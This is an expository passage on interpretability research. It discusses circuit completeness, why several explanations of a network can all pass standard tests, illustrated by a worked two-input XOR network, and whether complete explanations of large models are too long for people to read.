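Suppose attention head A does a job, and head B takes over when A is off. A circuit that contains only A works as well as the full model. But if we remove A from both, the circuit fails and the model still works, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B makes it complete. B also passes minimality, the usual test for whether every part of a circuit is needed, because the circuit fails if we remove B once A is gone.

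Checking every set K is rarely practical, since a circuit with 30 parts has over a billion such sets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a circuit can't always be faithful, complete and minimal at once.

### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation may pass even a strict test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at explanations of the same model that both looked valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms.

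In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, more than one algorithm matched the same network under causal abstraction, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network. They call such explanations non-identifiable, the statistical term for a quantity that the evidence doesn't uniquely determine.

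It is easy to construct an example by hand. This network outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

h1 = ReLU(a + b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| a | b | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two researchers could explain the network differently and both be right about every output. One could say that it uses h1 to count how many inputs are 1, then subtracts 2 if both are. The other could say that it uses the direction h1 − h2 to check whether at least one input is 1, then subtracts 1 if both are.

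Swapping values doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Take the input (1, 1) and replace one variable with its value from (0, 0). If we replace the count, the first account predicts 0 − 2 = −2. If we replace "at least one", the second predicts 0 − 1 = −1. The network gives the predicted output in each case, because the two swaps change its neurons in different ways. The accounts are also about equally simple. Choosing between them is like choosing whether a program stores a and b or a + b and a − b.

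A researcher who only wants to predict or control the network can use either account, but these tests don't show that the network represents a count rather than "at least one". Méloux and colleagues draw a similar distinction. An explanation may not have to be unique if the goal is prediction and control. If understanding requires a unique explanation, researchers need stricter criteria than the usual ones.

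### Explanations too long for people

A large model may also have no explanation that a person could read. ARC thinks trained networks will generally contain mathematical structures too complex for people to understand fully.

Memorised facts alone would make a complete explanation very long. Suppose a language model has learned a billion unrelated facts, and each takes 20 bits to state. No summary can make unrelated facts shorter, so stating them all would take 20 billion bits, or about 5,000 books of half a million characters each. A complete explanation would also have to describe how the model uses the facts.

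The usual reply is that nobody needs an explanation of everything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on a practical task, such as removing knowledge from a model, as one form of fruitfulness. An explanation of one behaviour can also be much shorter than a description of the network. The designer of ARC's circuit made 21 random choices to create the top half. The 23-bit explanation of why the output is always TRUE doesn't mention any of them, because they make no difference to that behaviour.

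Whether an explanation is complete enough for a purpose can be judged only if the researcher states that purpose precisely enough to know which errors matter. A rule that is right 95% of the time is good enough to predict what a network will usually do. But if the purpose is to rule out a rare and harmful output, the 5% of inputs where the rule fails may be the only ones that matter.

A partial explanation depends on what the rest of the network does. ARC gives the example of a vision network in which an early curve detector activates a later one. To guarantee that the later detector responds to curves, a researcher would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal. In practice, researchers assume no such neuron exists until someone finds one.
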